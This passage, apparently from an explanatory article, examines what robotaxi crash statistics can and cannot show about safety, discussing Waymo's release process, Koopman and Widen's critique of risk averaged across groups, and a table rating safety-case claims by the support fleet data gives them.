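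Waymo's main answer is that it doesn't use its crash record to decide on releases. It tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria, and its safety case argues that the remaining risk is reasonable. It has not published the criteria's limits for perception. According to its data page, the company claims that a release is "safe enough" before deploying it, then uses crash statistics to validate the process. Teoh and colleagues also write that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet safe.

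### Harm that an average hides

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that positive risk balance should not be the only criterion, because a favourable total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers would have injured 93 pedestrians, as in Waymo's benchmark, including one wheelchair user, and a network that is poor at recognising wheelchairs injured five wheelchair users. Added to the seven pedestrians that Waymo did injure, the total would be 12, still 87% below the benchmark, although wheelchair users faced five times the risk.

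Crash statistics leave out some harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. A car that blocks a fire engine may cause a death without hitting anyone. Koopman and Widen also point out that passengers who switch from buses and trains to robotaxis take on more risk, even if robotaxis are as safe as ordinary cars.

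Regulators already look beyond a fleet's average crash rate. NHTSA orders recalls when it finds a pattern of harm from a specific behaviour, and according to Koopman and Widen it has not traditionally weighed a vehicle's net benefit against the defect. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving despite the company's 95% figure.

Defenders of the outcome argument can reply that human drivers make all these mistakes too, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge. Waymo reports crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, and its injury crash rate for each is more than 80% lower than that of human drivers. This answers the objection for groups large enough for their crash rates to be measured. Waymo still needs to test the network on smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or people in rain capes.

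### The claims that fleet data can support

The table sorts typical claims in a safety case by what a fleet's record can do for them.

| Claim | Support from fleet data |
|---|---|
| On these streets in these years, the fleet had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers | Strong |
| The fleet has fewer fatal crashes | Too few miles so far |
| The latest release is no worse than the one before | Only large changes show, and only after the release |
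| The cars are safe on freeways, in snow or in a new city | None until they have driven there |
| The first release is acceptable | None |
| The detector loses a nearby person for half a second at most once in 100,000 encounters | None from crashes; recordings with checked labels can help |
| The developer's methods predict safety on the road | Good, if the developer wrote down its predictions first |

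A crash record doesn't support the claim about the detector because it measures only the product of the three factors in the ISCaP formula, one of which is the misperception rate. With seven injured pedestrians in 271 million miles, Waymo can claim with about 97.5% confidence that its fleet has at most one such crash per 19 million miles on these streets. The network might hardly ever miss anyone, or it might miss people often while a second sensor or cautious driving prevents the harm. If Waymo removed a lidar, the product could change sharply even with the same network, and the old record would no longer apply.

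The claim about the developer's methods is the most useful one for the next release. A company can use simulations and tests to predict its crash rate in a city before it starts driving there, then compare the prediction with the actual rate a year later. If the predictions hold in several cities, an assessor has a reason to trust the same methods in the next one. For a perception network, the company would have to predict how often the detector will lose people for half a second, then check the prediction against the fleet's recordings.
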